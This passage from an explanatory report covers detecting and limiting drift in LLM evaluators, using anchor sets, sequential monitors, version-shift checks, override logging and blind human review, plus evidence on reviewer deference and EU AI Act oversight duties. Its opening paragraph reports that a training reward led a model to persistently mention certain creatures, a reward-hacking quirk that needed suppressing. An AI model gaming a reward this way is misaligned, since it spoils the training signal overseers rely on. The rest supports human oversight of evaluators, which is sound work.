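In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality, and later removed the reward and filtered the training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model mentioned the creatures even more often than its predecessor. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress them. The support company would face the same problem after a bad recalibration. It could restore the old evaluator quickly, but it would still have to find the affected replies in its training data and retrain the chatbot.

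## How to detect that the standard has moved

If the support company's average score rises from 3.4 to 3.7, the replies may have improved or the evaluator may have started giving higher scores for the same quality. To tell which, the company needs some cases that stay the same.

### Building an anchor set

An anchor set supplies those cases. The company starts by choosing replies, say 100, that cover the main kinds of complaint and the whole range of quality. The range matters because an evaluator can be harsh on good work and generous to weak work, as all eleven models tested were on two of the four sets of English essays that Sunkavalli used. The company should also include plenty of replies near the pass mark, where a small shift in the standard changes the verdict.

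Replies for rescoring shouldn't be chosen by the evaluator's own scores. Some replies with low scores were unlucky and will tend to score higher next time, even if the evaluator hasn't changed. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022), a report on school tests, shows that the way testers select answers for rescoring can make both the agreement rate and the usual significance test misleading.

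Next, people score the replies without seeing the evaluator's scores. The company stores these human scores and keeps the anchors out of everything the evaluator learns from. If an anchor became a worked example in LangSmith or a stored case in MemAlign, the evaluator could copy the human score.

The evaluator then scores every anchor, and the company records the starting gap between the evaluator's average score and people's. If the evaluator averages 3.2 and people average 3.4, the gap is −0.2. After each change, the new version scores the same anchors under the same settings, and the company subtracts each reply's old score from its new one.

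Suppose the scores rise by 0.3 points on average, and the 100 individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance, is

0.8 / √100 = 0.08

The rise is 0.3 / 0.08 = 3.75 standard errors. If the evaluator hadn't moved, a difference this large would occur about three times in 10,000 tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 95 percent range for the true rise is about 0.14 to 0.46 points.

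Using the same replies each time makes the test more sensitive. If the company instead compared two separate samples of 100 replies, each with a standard deviation of 1.2 in its scores, the standard error of the difference in mean scores would be 0.17, about twice as large as with the same replies.

This calculation doesn't use the human scores, but they show whether the movement was an improvement. If the evaluator started 0.2 points below the human scores, a rise of 0.3 leaves it 0.1 points above them, which is closer than before. If it started 0.1 points above them, the same rise leaves it 0.4 points above, which is further away.

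The number of anchors depends on the smallest movement that matters. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a movement of δ points, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the company needs roughly

n = (2.8 × s / δ)²

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. At s = 0.8, that means 56 anchors for a movement of 0.3 points and about 500 for a movement of 0.1.

Sunkavalli also tried watching the evaluator's agreement with people instead of its score level. With 20 essays, this caught the largest version change (a fall of 133 points) 77 percent of the time. Comparing score levels caught it at least 86 percent of the time and also showed the direction and size of the change, which the company would need in order to correct it.

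Testing organisations have long used the same arithmetic on human scorers. The US national school assessment compared scores that different people gave to the same answers, sometimes in different years. According to *t statistics*, from the government's education statistics centre (NCES), scoring stopped if the average difference was more than 1.5 standard errors from zero, and resumed only after a trainer and a supervisor had agreed on a remedy. When many answers were compared, this strict limit stopped scoring unnecessarily in about 15 percent of comparisons, which is reasonable if a pause causes little disruption.

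### Checking for drift at any time

A single before-and-after test works well when the company knows the date of the change. But suppliers can alter or withdraw a model without warning. Sunkavalli rescored 12 fixed essays on a schedule and found that one of the study's 12 models had become unavailable partway through. An evaluator like LangSmith's can also change whenever somebody corrects it, so the company may want to check continuously.

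Ordinary significance tests aren't designed to be repeated after every new score. Each test carries a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, so the overall risk grows with repetition. In *Who Drifted*, a test repeated this way raised a false alarm in 75 percent of runs, even though the evaluator never changed.

*Who Drifted* studies a common arrangement in which a cheap model scores every item, a stronger model scores a sample, and engineers respond when scores fall. A fall could mean that the product has got worse or that the strong model has become stricter. If the engineers guess wrong, they may undo a good release or ignore a real fault.

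The proposed monitor mixes anchors, which are items with fixed human scores, into the work. Once every five items, the strong model scores an anchor drawn at random from a set of 200. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the model's scores and the human scores moves by more than chance would explain, the model has changed.

The test for this resembles a series of bets. It keeps an evidence value that starts at 1, and after each anchor multiplies it by

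e = 1 + λ(g − g₀)

Here g is the gap between the evaluator's score and the human score, rescaled so that 0.5 means they agree and 1 means the evaluator is as generous as possible. g₀ is the average of g before monitoring began. λ is the size of the bet, which the software sets before reading the anchor's new score. The bet in this formula is that the evaluator has become more generous. A second formula, with the sign reversed, is used to bet that it has become stricter.

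If the evaluator hasn't changed, g averages g₀, so the multiplier averages 1 and the evidence value doesn't tend to grow. It tends to grow when g averages more than g₀. Suppose g₀ is 0.5, λ is 1, and the evaluator starts giving every anchor 0.8 points more than people do on the five-point scale. Then g is 0.6 and each anchor multiplies the evidence value by 1.1, so the value reaches 2.6 after ten anchors and passes 100 after 49. Real scores vary from case to case, so in practice it would take longer.

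Ville's inequality limits the false alarms. If a value starts at 1, never goes below zero and has no tendency to grow, the chance that it ever reaches c is at most 1/c, however long the monitoring lasts and however often somebody looks. The software tracks ten evidence values, one for each direction on each of the five scoring criteria. To keep the total risk of a false alarm to 10 percent, it allows each value 1 percent and raises the alarm when any reaches 100.

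*Who Drifted* tested the monitor on simulated streams built from real scores of chatbot answers and summaries. Each stream had 1,200 items, and any change to the evaluator came at item 300. One change replaced the model with a slightly more lenient one. Another switched to the stricter instructions described at the start, which reserve the top score for flawless work.

| Result | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
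|---|---|---|
| False alarms with no change, evidence test | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms with no change, repeated ordinary test | 75% | 67% |
| Lenient model detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Median delay | 498 items | 555 items |
| Lenient model detected with 50 anchors, one every 20 items | 4 of 60 runs | 4 of 60 runs |
| Strict instructions correctly blamed on the evaluator | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |
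| Median delay | 370 items | 205 items |

The lenient model raised average scores by less than 0.3 points on a five-point scale, so detecting a small shift took hundreds of items, even with 200 anchors.

The strict instructions were a harder test of attribution because they lowered the product's scores and could also set off the product alarm. The monitor attributes the change to the evaluator if the anchor alarm comes first or within a set number of items after the product alarm. With a limit of 50 items, it correctly attributed the change to the evaluator in 91 of 120 runs on chatbot answers. Raising the limit to 300 items increased that to the 110 in the table. Too few anchors can be worse than a slow alarm because they can lead to the wrong attribution. In a separate test with a large artificial change and only 50 anchors, one every 20 items, the monitor wrongly attributed the change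 to the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 58 of 60 on summaries.

Users' corrections usually make an evaluator more lenient, and the product alarm can't detect this because it responds only to falling scores. The support company's replies could get worse while its evaluator became more generous, leaving the average score flat. The anchors would show that the evaluator had changed, but the company would have to rescore the replies to find out that they had got worse.

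The full monitor costs about 64 percent as much as having the strong model score everything, and the anchors account for about a third of the monitor's cost. The monitor combines the anchors from all topics, so it would be slow to detect a change that affected only replies about broken parcels.

### Level, order and fineness

The average score can stay the same while individual scores change a great deal. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) had already found that a newer or larger evaluator isn't reliably better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) examined what changes when one version replaces another by having three open models and their successors score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same rubric. The proposals included 48 anchors and at least 220 others.

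They describe an evaluator's score as

score = g(w · z + b)

In this formula, z holds the evaluator's assessments of a proposal on each criterion, w is the weight each criterion gets, b is a constant, and g converts the total into a score. A change in b raises or lowers all the scores. A change in w alters what the evaluator rewards, so some proposals overtake others. If g becomes flatter, proposals of different quality get the same score.

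Each of the three replacements mainly showed one of these changes. Qwen 3.6 scored proposals about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5 did, which is a change in level. Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, and the strongest third 0.43 higher. The two shifts largely cancelled out, so its average moved by only 0.11.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, so a manager who spot-checked the explanations would probably not have noticed a problem. Rewording the instructions restored some of the variation in scores, and the model didn't have this problem when it scored computer code. The support company would therefore have to test an evaluator with the company's own instructions and kind of work.

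Zhang and Yang propose three checks on the anchors, in this order:

| What changed | Sign on the anchors | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Fineness | More than half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed work differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new version |
| What the evaluator rewards | The two versions' rankings agree less than each version's ranking agrees with its own on a second run | Rescore earlier cases with the new version, or keep the old one |
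| Level | More than 10 percent of anchors cross the pass mark | Adjust the scores |

The order matters because adjusting the scores is the easiest repair, but it works only when they have shifted up or down overall. No formula can recover a ranking from identical scores, or restore the earlier ranking after the evaluator has changed what it rewards.

A second run of the same version is needed because an evaluator's scores vary between runs. When the same version of Qwen scored the proposals again, between 24 and 29 percent of its top-rated group changed. After the upgrade, 37 percent changed, so the upgrade accounted for only about 12 percentage points. For Gemma, the upgrade accounted for about 35 points.

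The ranking check is too strict if applied literally, though. It flags every pair for which Zhang and Yang ran the repeats, including Qwen and a pair of OpenAI models, both of which they treat as suitable for adjustment. An operator who used the check would have to decide how much reordering to tolerate.

Zhang and Yang set the other limits by convention and finalized them after seeing some of the results. They then applied the limits for fineness and level to two new pairs of models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's larger V4 model was more generous than its smaller one. Both pairs needed adjustment under these limits.

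Zhang and Yang checked the anchor results for the OpenAI pair on 220 more proposals. The anchors had correctly shown that GPT-5.5 was stricter, but they understated the effect. Of the anchors, 12.5 percent had crossed the pass mark, compared with 33 percent of the larger set. Adjusting the old scores cut the 33 percent to 19 percent. Zhang and Yang suggest that about 24 anchors, chosen to cover sound and flawed work, are enough for an evaluator that is working properly, and that any result close to a limit needs a larger sample.

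A company should also adjust the figure it actually uses. A support company that pays bonuses on its pass rate, for example, should adjust the pass rate rather than the average score. In a study of workplace tasks, Lyu and Thompson found that formulas that corrected the average score typically left the share of acceptable answers off by 10.7 percentage points. Directly fitting the chance of acceptance reduced the overall error to 0.1 points or less.

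### When some movement is wanted

A deliberate recalibration is supposed to move some scores, so movement alone isn't a fault. Before making the change, the company should write down which anchors ought to move, in which direction and by how much. Otherwise it will be too easy to see the results and decide they were what everyone wanted.

Suppose the company decides that a replacement offer without a delivery date deserves a 4 instead of a 3. Thirty of its 100 anchors are such replies. The company has people rescore these 30 and predicts that the evaluator's scores for them will rise by 0.7 to 1.3 points. It also decides that the average score of the other 70 should move by no more than 0.2 points in either direction.

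Suppose the average score over all 100 anchors rises by 0.3, as in the earlier calculation. The 30 chosen replies may have risen by a full point while the others stayed the same, which is what the company wanted. Or all 100 may have risen by 0.3, which would mean the evaluator has become more lenient overall and made less than a third of the intended correction. The company can tell which happened only by looking at the two groups separately.

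The company must also avoid treating "no significant change" as proof that nothing changed. If the other 70 anchors rise by 0.1 on average, with the same standard deviation of 0.8, the 95 percent range runs from −0.09 to 0.29. That range includes zero, so the rise is not statistically significant, but the true rise could still be above the limit of 0.2. The company can conclude that the limit has held only if the whole range falls within it, which may take more anchors.

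The other checks need similar changes. The company should apply the ranking check mainly to the 70 replies that weren't supposed to move, since the recalibration deliberately changes where the other 30 rank. It should check all 100 replies for a loss of fine distinctions, because an evaluator that gives nearly every reply a 4 isn't useful.

The continuous test can also keep running on the 70 replies without new human scores. For the 30 with new scores, the company must record a new starting gap and restart the test at an evidence value of 1. Each restart has its own allowance for false alarms, so frequent restarts weaken the overall guarantee.

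The company should compare each new version with the original as well as with the version before it. Ten updates that each raise the 70 unrelated anchors by 0.03 points would look harmless individually, but together they would raise the standard by 0.3 points. The feedback loop described earlier can produce such small steps. A limit on total movement since the last deliberate change in the standard would catch the accumulated drift.

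*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how language models treat countries in conflict, shows how a team can commit in advance. The researchers used 20 pairs of answers to revise their evaluator's instructions, and they set the condition for accepting the second revision before they saw its results. They held back another 179 pairs until the instructions were final, then scored them once. One weakness is that the people who made the human labels had seen an earlier evaluator's assessments.

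### When anchors become out of date

Anchors can reveal a change only in the kinds of work they contain. When new kinds of cases arrive, such as the complaints about spoiled food mentioned earlier, the evaluator may score them wrongly while every anchor score stays the same. A rubric edit can also pass its benchmark and still shift the evaluator's judgements on other kinds of work.

The company therefore also needs human scores for a fresh random sample of current replies. The recommendation service described earlier does something similar with its weekly sample. According to *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, the service declares drift if the evaluator's agreement with the majority label falls more than two standard deviations below the average human rater's. It also adds the sample to its tuning cases, which is a good use of expensive labels,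 provided that each sample is used to test the evaluator before tuning it.

Human scores can become outdated too, as they would after the switch to refunds only. An evaluator that correctly applied the new policy would then appear to have drifted. *Who Drifted* recommends relabelling anchors periodically against the current standard. Before replacing any anchors, the company should score both the old and new sets with the same version of the evaluator. Otherwise it can't tell whether a later change in scores comes from the evaluator or from the new cases.

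### How repeated tuning wears out a test set

An anchor set also becomes less informative if the company keeps using it to choose between versions of the evaluator. Suppose 20 rewrites of the instructions are equally good, and the measured error of each varies by chance with a standard error of 0.05 points. If these variations are independent, the rewrite with the lowest measured error will look about 0.09 points better than it is. That apparent gain comes from chance results on those anchors and would disappear on new replies.

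This is a form of overfitting, in which a system is fitted too closely to the cases used to develop it. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two sets of instructions each got 16 of 24 development cases right, but their accuracy differed by more than 8 percentage points on 120 new cases. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises researchers never to report final quality on data they used to improve or select a prompt.

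An evaluator can overfit to the anchors even if nobody looks at the anchors themselves. An operator tries a change, keeps it if the error falls, and then tries another. Some of the changes kept really help, and others only happen to suit the anchors. Each round builds on the changes already kept, so the lucky gains accumulate. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) analyses this problem, known as adaptive overfitting, and gives a method for reusing a test set more safely. The standard error calculated earlier assumes that nobody used the anchors to choose the evaluator, so after many rounds it understates the uncertainty.

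Evidence from machine-learning competitions is more reassuring. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than a hundred competitions that found little severe overfitting from ordinary use of their leaderboards. It also cites studies that rebuilt well-known image tests with new pictures and found that accuracy changed but the ranking of the models largely stayed the same. This only partly reassures an operator who cares mainly about the level of the scores, and an anchor set of 100 is far smaller than the usual image test.

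One remedy is to tune and test the evaluator on different cases. *AutoRefine* (2026), a system for tuning evaluators of computer code, finds possible improvements on one set of cases, chooses the final instructions on a second and tests them on a third. It also pairs every new reason to fail work with a new reason to pass it, which keeps the evaluator from drifting towards rejecting everything.

Another remedy is to reveal less about the results. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* describes a method called the Ladder, which updates the published result only when a new version improves on it by a large enough margin. The support company could similarly show the people who tune the evaluator only whether it passed, and hold back some anchors for a yearly check. But extensive tuning can still make a set of anchors unreliable even when the only feedback is pass or fail, so the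 company will eventually need new ones.

### When the people who relabel have moved

New anchors need new human scores, and the people who give them may have become stricter or more lenient. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes such changes among people who scored school tests. Their scoring of mathematics stayed fairly stable, but they became slightly stricter on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. The overall effect was less than one point on scales of more than 400 points.

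Trained scorers in a testing programme probably hold their standard better than team leaders who see an evaluator's scores all day. If the team leaders have drifted along with the evaluator, having them relabel the anchors would make the drifted standard look correct.

The company can check for this by mixing in old replies that no policy change affects, much as the Duke study repeated an unchanged research idea. The people relabelling shouldn't know which replies these are or see any earlier scores. Suppose scores rise by an average of 0.4 points for the anchors affected by a new policy and 0.3 for the unaffected replies. Then about 0.1 of the rise is likely to come from the policy, and the rest suggests that the people have become more generous. The company should keep the original human scores alongside the new ones so that it can make this comparison years later.

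## Keeping override meaningful while limiting what it teaches

A team leader who changes reply A's score from a 3 to a 4 is making a decision about one reply. If the evaluator learns from the change immediately, that decision also affects how it scores replies the leader has never read. The main safeguard is to apply the override to its own case at once, but change the shared standard only through a separate decision based on more evidence than one person's correction.

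An agent whose bonus depends on reply A shouldn't have to wait a month for a fair score, and if the team leader's correction is wrong, only that reply is affected. A mistaken change to the standard can affect thousands of replies, and any model trained on the scores, before anyone notices. Texas separates score corrections from changes to the standard, since its scoring program doesn't learn from successful rescoring requests.

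*PromptOps* takes the opposite approach and has software keep revising the evaluator's instructions as feedback accumulates, within limits on model calls, delay and human effort. This is faster and needs fewer staff. It is reasonable when the feedback comes from a fair sample and nobody's pay depends on the scores, but users' corrections often meet neither condition.

### One correction, from override to release

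When the team leader enters the 4, reply A immediately counts as a 4. The log keeps the evaluator's 3 beside it, with the evaluator's version, the leader's name, the date and the reason. The reason should show whether the evaluator missed a fact, misapplied the rubric or correctly applied a rule that the leader thinks is wrong, because each problem needs a different fix. Existing tools support much of this. For example, Databricks' version of MLflow can store a human score with its source and a written rationale.

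Next, a second reviewer scores reply A without seeing the 3 or the 4. If this reviewer also chooses a 4, the company has better evidence that the evaluator made a mistake. If the reviewer chooses a 3, the two people may be reading the rubric differently, and the case goes to whoever maintains the rubric. The leader's 4 stands in the meantime, because the leader couldn't really override the evaluator if a colleague had to agree first. The company may need an exception when the leader's own bonus depends on the score, and could show the 4 immediately but wait for the second reviewer's score before paying the bonus.

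The company then groups the correction with similar ones. These overrides can show where the evaluator may be wrong, but the company needs a random sample to measure the error. Suppose that in one month, 40 overrides raise the scores of replies that offered a replacement without a delivery date. The company draws 100 such replies at random and has people score them blind, taking the median if several people score the same reply. If people score 45 replies one point higher than the evaluator did and 5 one point lower, the evaluator is on average 0.4 points too strict on such replies. If the counts are 12 and 10, the average error is only 0.02 points, and the overrides probably came from borderline cases on which readers disagree.

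If the fault is real, someone drafts a change and applies it to a copy of the evaluator. The copy scores the same replies as the live version, but nobody acts on its scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which draws mostly on work with legal and commercial documents, describes a similar cycle in which developers ran an evaluator on cases that experts had scored, studied the mismatches and revised the instructions, for six rounds. The support company should also list every reply whose score changes. If the scores of 1,500 of last month's 10,000 replies change and 1,300 of those replies lack a delivery date, a person should read a sample of the other 200, which the change wasn't supposed to affect.

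The new version must then pass the anchor tests. Databricks supplies sample code for comparing an old and a new evaluator with human scores. The code uses only the first human score it finds for each case, so a company with two reviewers per reply would have to adapt the code, or the comparison would ignore their disagreements.

A named owner makes the final decision, preferably someone whose pay doesn't depend on the scores. The tests can show that the copy does what its designers intended, but they can't determine whether a reply without a delivery date deserves a 4. To judge that, the owner might check whether customers who received such replies wrote in again to ask when the parcel would come.

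The software stores the approved version's number with every score that version produces. A manager who sees the average rise in October can then check whether version 12 replaced version 11 that month. The company also keeps version 11 ready to run. Reverting to it should need fewer approvals than adopting a new version, because version 11 has already passed its tests. The company can then use the stored version numbers to find the scores that need redoing.

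If the evaluator wrongly marks down 50 of the agents' replies a week and the repair process takes three weeks, 150 replies will get the wrong score in the meantime. The company can reduce the harm without changing the standard for anything else, either by sending that kind of reply to a person until the repair is done or by rescoring the 150 afterwards.

### Meta's system for business chatbots

Luo and Gao described a working system of this kind at Meta in September 2026. It evaluates conversations between customers and businesses' chatbots, so whether an answer about delivery times is correct depends on what that business has promised. All the evaluators take their facts from one shared store, so no two judge the same conversation on different information. Each evaluator answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the chatbot took the right action, and a separate set of rules combines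 the answers into an overall result. Meta can therefore change its definition of success without altering any evaluator, and can see whether it changed the definition or an evaluator.

The evaluators and a human reviewer judge each sampled conversation independently. If they agree, their verdict is final; otherwise, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both verdicts and the evaluators' reasoning. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them. The blind first review prevents the anchoring that Schroeder and colleagues measured, and the most skilled people spend their time on disputed cases. But if the reviewer and the evaluators make the same mistake, it goes undetected at this stage, so Meta also needs its separate audits.

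When a reviewer and the evaluator disagree, Meta may correct the reviewer, clarify the guidelines or improve the evaluator, depending on where the fault lies. *SAGE* (2026) describes an evaluator that works on a similar principle. Consistent application of a written policy exposed errors even in cases that experts had labelled, so the evaluator critiques human labels as well as learning from them. After a disagreement, its developers may revise either the policy or the stored precedents.

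Meta also tests its reviewers every two weeks on a reference set that it updates with settled disagreements, and it uses the set to decide who does which work. It also adds such cases to their ordinary queues without telling them. These tests led to more than 70 reassignments. Meta tests new versions of the evaluators on a different, fixed set that experts have checked. When quality fell below a set limit, Meta investigated, and the share of failed conversations caught on one product recovered from 58 to 80 percent. On another product, the share of missing-information failures caught recovered from 24 to 81 percent.

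The table shows how the evaluators' net detection rate (defects caught minus false alarms) changed over successive audits.

| Audit | Failures that were the chatbot's fault | Failures caused by missing business information |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Fourth and final | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human reviewers with the evaluators' help, final audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

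As long as the evaluators' error rates stay the same, the net detection rate also determines how much of a real change the company will see:

measured change = net detection rate × true change

If the true share of faulty conversations fell by 10 percentage points, evaluators at 0.550 would report a fall of 5.5 points. At the initial −0.022, they would have reported a rise of 0.2 points.

Luo and Gao found that people and evaluators working together judged whether a chatbot had completed its task more accurately than either did alone. For one chatbot, the evaluators alone were right 75.6 percent of the time, people alone 67.9 percent, and the two together 82.1 percent. For a second chatbot, evaluators and people were each right 75.0 percent of the time alone and 81.7 percent together. Luo and Gao reported no confidence intervals for these comparisons.

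The improvement eventually stopped. In a continuous record for one chatbot, the evaluators' net detection rate for the chatbot's own failures rose by 0.55 in four and a half months, while the human reviewers' rates rose by 0.11 to 0.16 on the four measures. Over the next ten weeks, both sets of rates barely changed, except that the evaluators lost about two fifths of their gain on missing information. After that, the reviewers' labels always matched the auditors'. Luo and Gao regard the reviewers' accuracy from that point as unmeasurable rather than perfect. They don't explain the change, but when two sets of human labels never differ, an operator should check whether people are still producing them independently.

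Meta revised its guidelines, evaluators, training and audit samples during the same period, so the study can't show which of these produced the gains. It also doesn't test how well the system would handle users' corrections. Meta assigned conversations to its reviewers, whereas a team leader at the support company chooses which scores to contest and may profit from the result. The study is therefore better evidence for blind review of sampled cases than for any particular way of learning from overrides.

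### Personal, team and shared baselines

A company could avoid much of this process by giving each user a separate baseline. AssessPrep, a school assessment product, does something like this. According to company publicity in Business News This Week, each teacher grades some answers first, and the AI uses those grades as a reference for the rest. No grade is final until the teacher approves it.

Personal baselines limit steering, because one teacher's odd grades affect only the scripts that teacher marks, but a 4 from one teacher no longer means the same as a 4 from another. That hardly matters for feedback on a class essay, since pupils have always had strict and lenient teachers. It matters a lot if a school compares classes or awards places by grade. At the support company, a personal baseline would let each team leader set the standard for their own bonus.

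A separate baseline for each team suits groups whose work differs, such as one that handles refunds and one that handles complaints from bereaved customers. Scores remain comparable within a team, but its members may all benefit from a softer standard, so they have little reason to object when it loosens. A single shared baseline makes scores comparable across teams and gives other teams a reason to resist attempts to steer it, but anyone who does steer it changes everyone's scores.

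Baselines for smaller groups also rest on less evidence. Suppose 50 team leaders in ten teams each score 10 randomly chosen replies, and the differences from the evaluator's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. A shared adjustment based on all 500 scores has a standard error of about 0.04 points. A team's adjustment is based on 50 scores and has a standard error of about 0.11. A personal adjustment is based on only 10 and has a standard error of about 0.25, so many of the differences between personal adjustments would be noise.

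Whether a shared baseline works can depend on the criterion. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that on four of its measures, a correction to the evaluator's scores held up whichever annotator's ratings it came from. On three others it didn't, because the human ratings varied between annotators. Most team leaders would agree on whether a reply contains a delivery date, so the company can easily share a baseline for that, but they may not agree on whether a reply is warm enough. For warmth, the choice of annotators largely sets the standard, so the owner should make that choice openly.

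### A fixed core with a capped local adjustment

The company can combine the two by keeping one core score for everyone and letting each team adjust it slightly. With a cap of half a point, the formula is

local score = core score + max(−0.5, min(0.5, t))

where t is the adjustment that the team's own evidence supports. If a team's blind audit suggests that the core is 0.8 points too strict for its work, its local scores rise by 0.5. A reply with a core score of 3.6 becomes a 4.1. Two teams' local standards can never differ by more than one point.

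The cap should apply to each reply's score rather than the team's average. Otherwise, a team could raise the scores of replies about broken parcels by two points, and if those replies made up a tenth of its work, its average would rise by only 0.2.

A half-point adjustment can also change the pass rate substantially when many replies score just below the pass mark. If half of a team's replies have a core score of 4 or more and another 30 percent score from 3.5 up to 4, the maximum adjustment raises the pass rate from 50 to 80 percent. The company should therefore use core scores for bonuses, comparisons between teams and training its chatbot. Teams can use local scores for coaching, where a standard that fits their work is helpful.

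A cap will sometimes limit a team that is right. The team with evidence for 0.8 remains 0.3 points short, however much more evidence it gathers. If several teams reach the cap in the same direction, the core is probably wrong, and the owner should review it.

### Expiry dates and limits per user

Old corrections can keep affecting scores long after the policy behind them has changed. Expiry dates catch the ones people forget to remove. For example, each correction might expire after six months unless someone renews it. A more gradual version halves a correction's weight every six months, leaving an eighth of the original weight after 18 months.

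Expiry works badly for rare cases. The support company may get only one complaint a year about a damaged lithium battery, and the correction that taught the evaluator about the fire risk would lapse before the next one arrived. Corrections about safety or rare cases should come up for review instead of expiring automatically. Expiry also changes the evaluator. If 30 corrections lapse on the same night, the standard can shift without anyone deciding that it should, so the company has to give the resulting version a number and test it like any other.

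Limiting how many corrections count from each user prevents one very active person from setting the standard for everyone. It can also discard much of the evidence, because a few people often supply most of the feedback. Suppose 10 of 200 users make 400 of a month's 500 corrections, and the company counts no more than five from each person. It keeps 50 of those 400, and at most 150 of the 500 overall. The discarded corrections may include the best ones, since the most active users could be battery specialists.

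The limit should therefore apply only to what the evaluator learns. A specialist who finds 40 dangerous replies must be able to override all 40 immediately. Five can count towards the next recalibration, and the other 35 can go to a person who checks whether the claim about batteries is true. If it is, the owner can change the rule on that basis, regardless of how many people complained.

### Overrides that exist only on paper

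Limiting what an override teaches is pointless if people can't really override anything. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples under the EU's AI Act, describes a ride-hailing platform where human oversight of drivers' pay "exists formally", but in practice an algorithm alone determines the pay and appeals rarely change the result.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four conditions that an effective overseer must meet: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An override button gives the team leader only causal power, which means roughly that changing the score has an effect. The other three mean roughly that the leader knows enough about the case to judge it, is in a fit state to judge carefully, and wants to get it right.

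Reviewers often lack time. Someone who has to confirm 300 scores in a seven-hour shift has 84 seconds for each, including the time to read the conversation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when people must approve every decision, pressure to process more of them turns review into rubber-stamping. An override usually takes longer than an approval because the reviewer has to choose a new score and explain it, so a target for cases per hour penalises the reviewers who override most often.

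Reviewers also defer to the machine. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) reviews evidence that this happens even when a person keeps formal authority over the decision. A better evaluator can make this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains that people find it harder to intervene reliably as an automated system becomes more capable, because they are needed most in rare situations for which automation has left them least prepared. For example, a team leader who sees 99 sound scores for every bad one gets little practice at spotting bad scores.

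People may also stop making corrections because they seem to have no effect. Separating override from learning increases this risk. The leader fixes reply A on Monday, sees the same mistake on Tuesday and reasonably concludes that the company ignored the correction. The software should report what happened, for example that the correction and 39 others led to version 12, or that a blind reviewer disagreed and why. If a correction is rejected with a reason, the leader at least learns what evidence would change the outcome.

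*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several remedies for deference. Reviewers can commit to their own judgement before they see the recommendation, give a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and train on cases with known errors. Managers can audit a sample of approvals and make sure nobody's career suffers for overriding. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) calls deciding first the best-studied structural remedy. It reduces overreliance, but people like and trust such designs less. The support company could limit the annoyance by hiding the evaluator's score on one reply in ten, chosen at random. Reviewers could still defer on the other nine, but the company would learn how large the problem is.

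The people being scored also need a way to contest their scores. A support agent knows things about a conversation that the team leader doesn't, such as what the customer said on the phone beforehand. If only the leader can contest a score, the agent's protection depends on the leader's time and goodwill.

### Measuring whether people can overrule the evaluator

Like the acceptance rate discussed earlier, the number of overrides can't show whether the evaluator is accurate or the reviewers are inattentive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a category of safeguards that measures oversight with behavioural tests, which can show the difference.

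One test is to plant errors. The company takes replies with well-established human scores, shows reviewers scores that are two points off, and counts how many they correct. If they correct 26 of 40, the rate is 65 percent, with a 95 percent range of roughly 50 to 80 percent. The company should also count how many correct scores the same reviewers change, since a reviewer who changes every score would catch every planted error. Subtracting this second rate from the first gives the net detection rate that Meta uses.

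Half of the planted scores should be too high and half too low. Reviewers who catch 18 of the 20 low scores and 8 of the 20 high ones also have an overall rate of 65 percent, but their overrides mostly raise scores. The planted scores must never reach an agent's record or the evaluator's stored corrections. They should also resemble the evaluator's real mistakes, because reviewers will catch absurd errors more easily than plausible ones.

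Time to reversal measures how long a wrong score does harm. The clock should start when someone contests the score and stop when the company has undone its consequences, for example by recalculating a bonus. Cases that are still open must count too, because an average of only the finished ones will look better if the company never answers the hardest complaints.

Repeat corrections show whether the slower path to the shared standard works. Suppose that before version 12, users correct 40 of every 1,000 replacement offers for lacking a delivery date. If they correct only 5 of every 1,000 afterwards, the change has probably worked. If the rate stays at 40, either the repair failed or the owner decided against the users and hasn't persuaded them. But the rate can also fall because users have given up on making corrections. To check, the company can have reviewers score a random sample of such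 replies blind. If the evaluator's scores are still as far from people's scores as before, the fault remains and users have given up.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these ideas legal requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. An evaluator whose scores help to set employees' pay would probably qualify. The Commission's examples include a tutoring platform that combines pupils' ratings, punctuality and completed lessons into a score and suspends tutors who stay below 4 out of 5 for three weeks. An evaluator that scores only a chatbot's replies would probably fall outside the employment category. The Act's list, as reproduced by Media & Learning (2026), also covers systems for evaluating learning outcomes, which would include many essay graders. Discussing the Commission's draft guidelines, datenrecht.ch explains that adding a human reviewer doesn't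 stop a system from being high-risk, because human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

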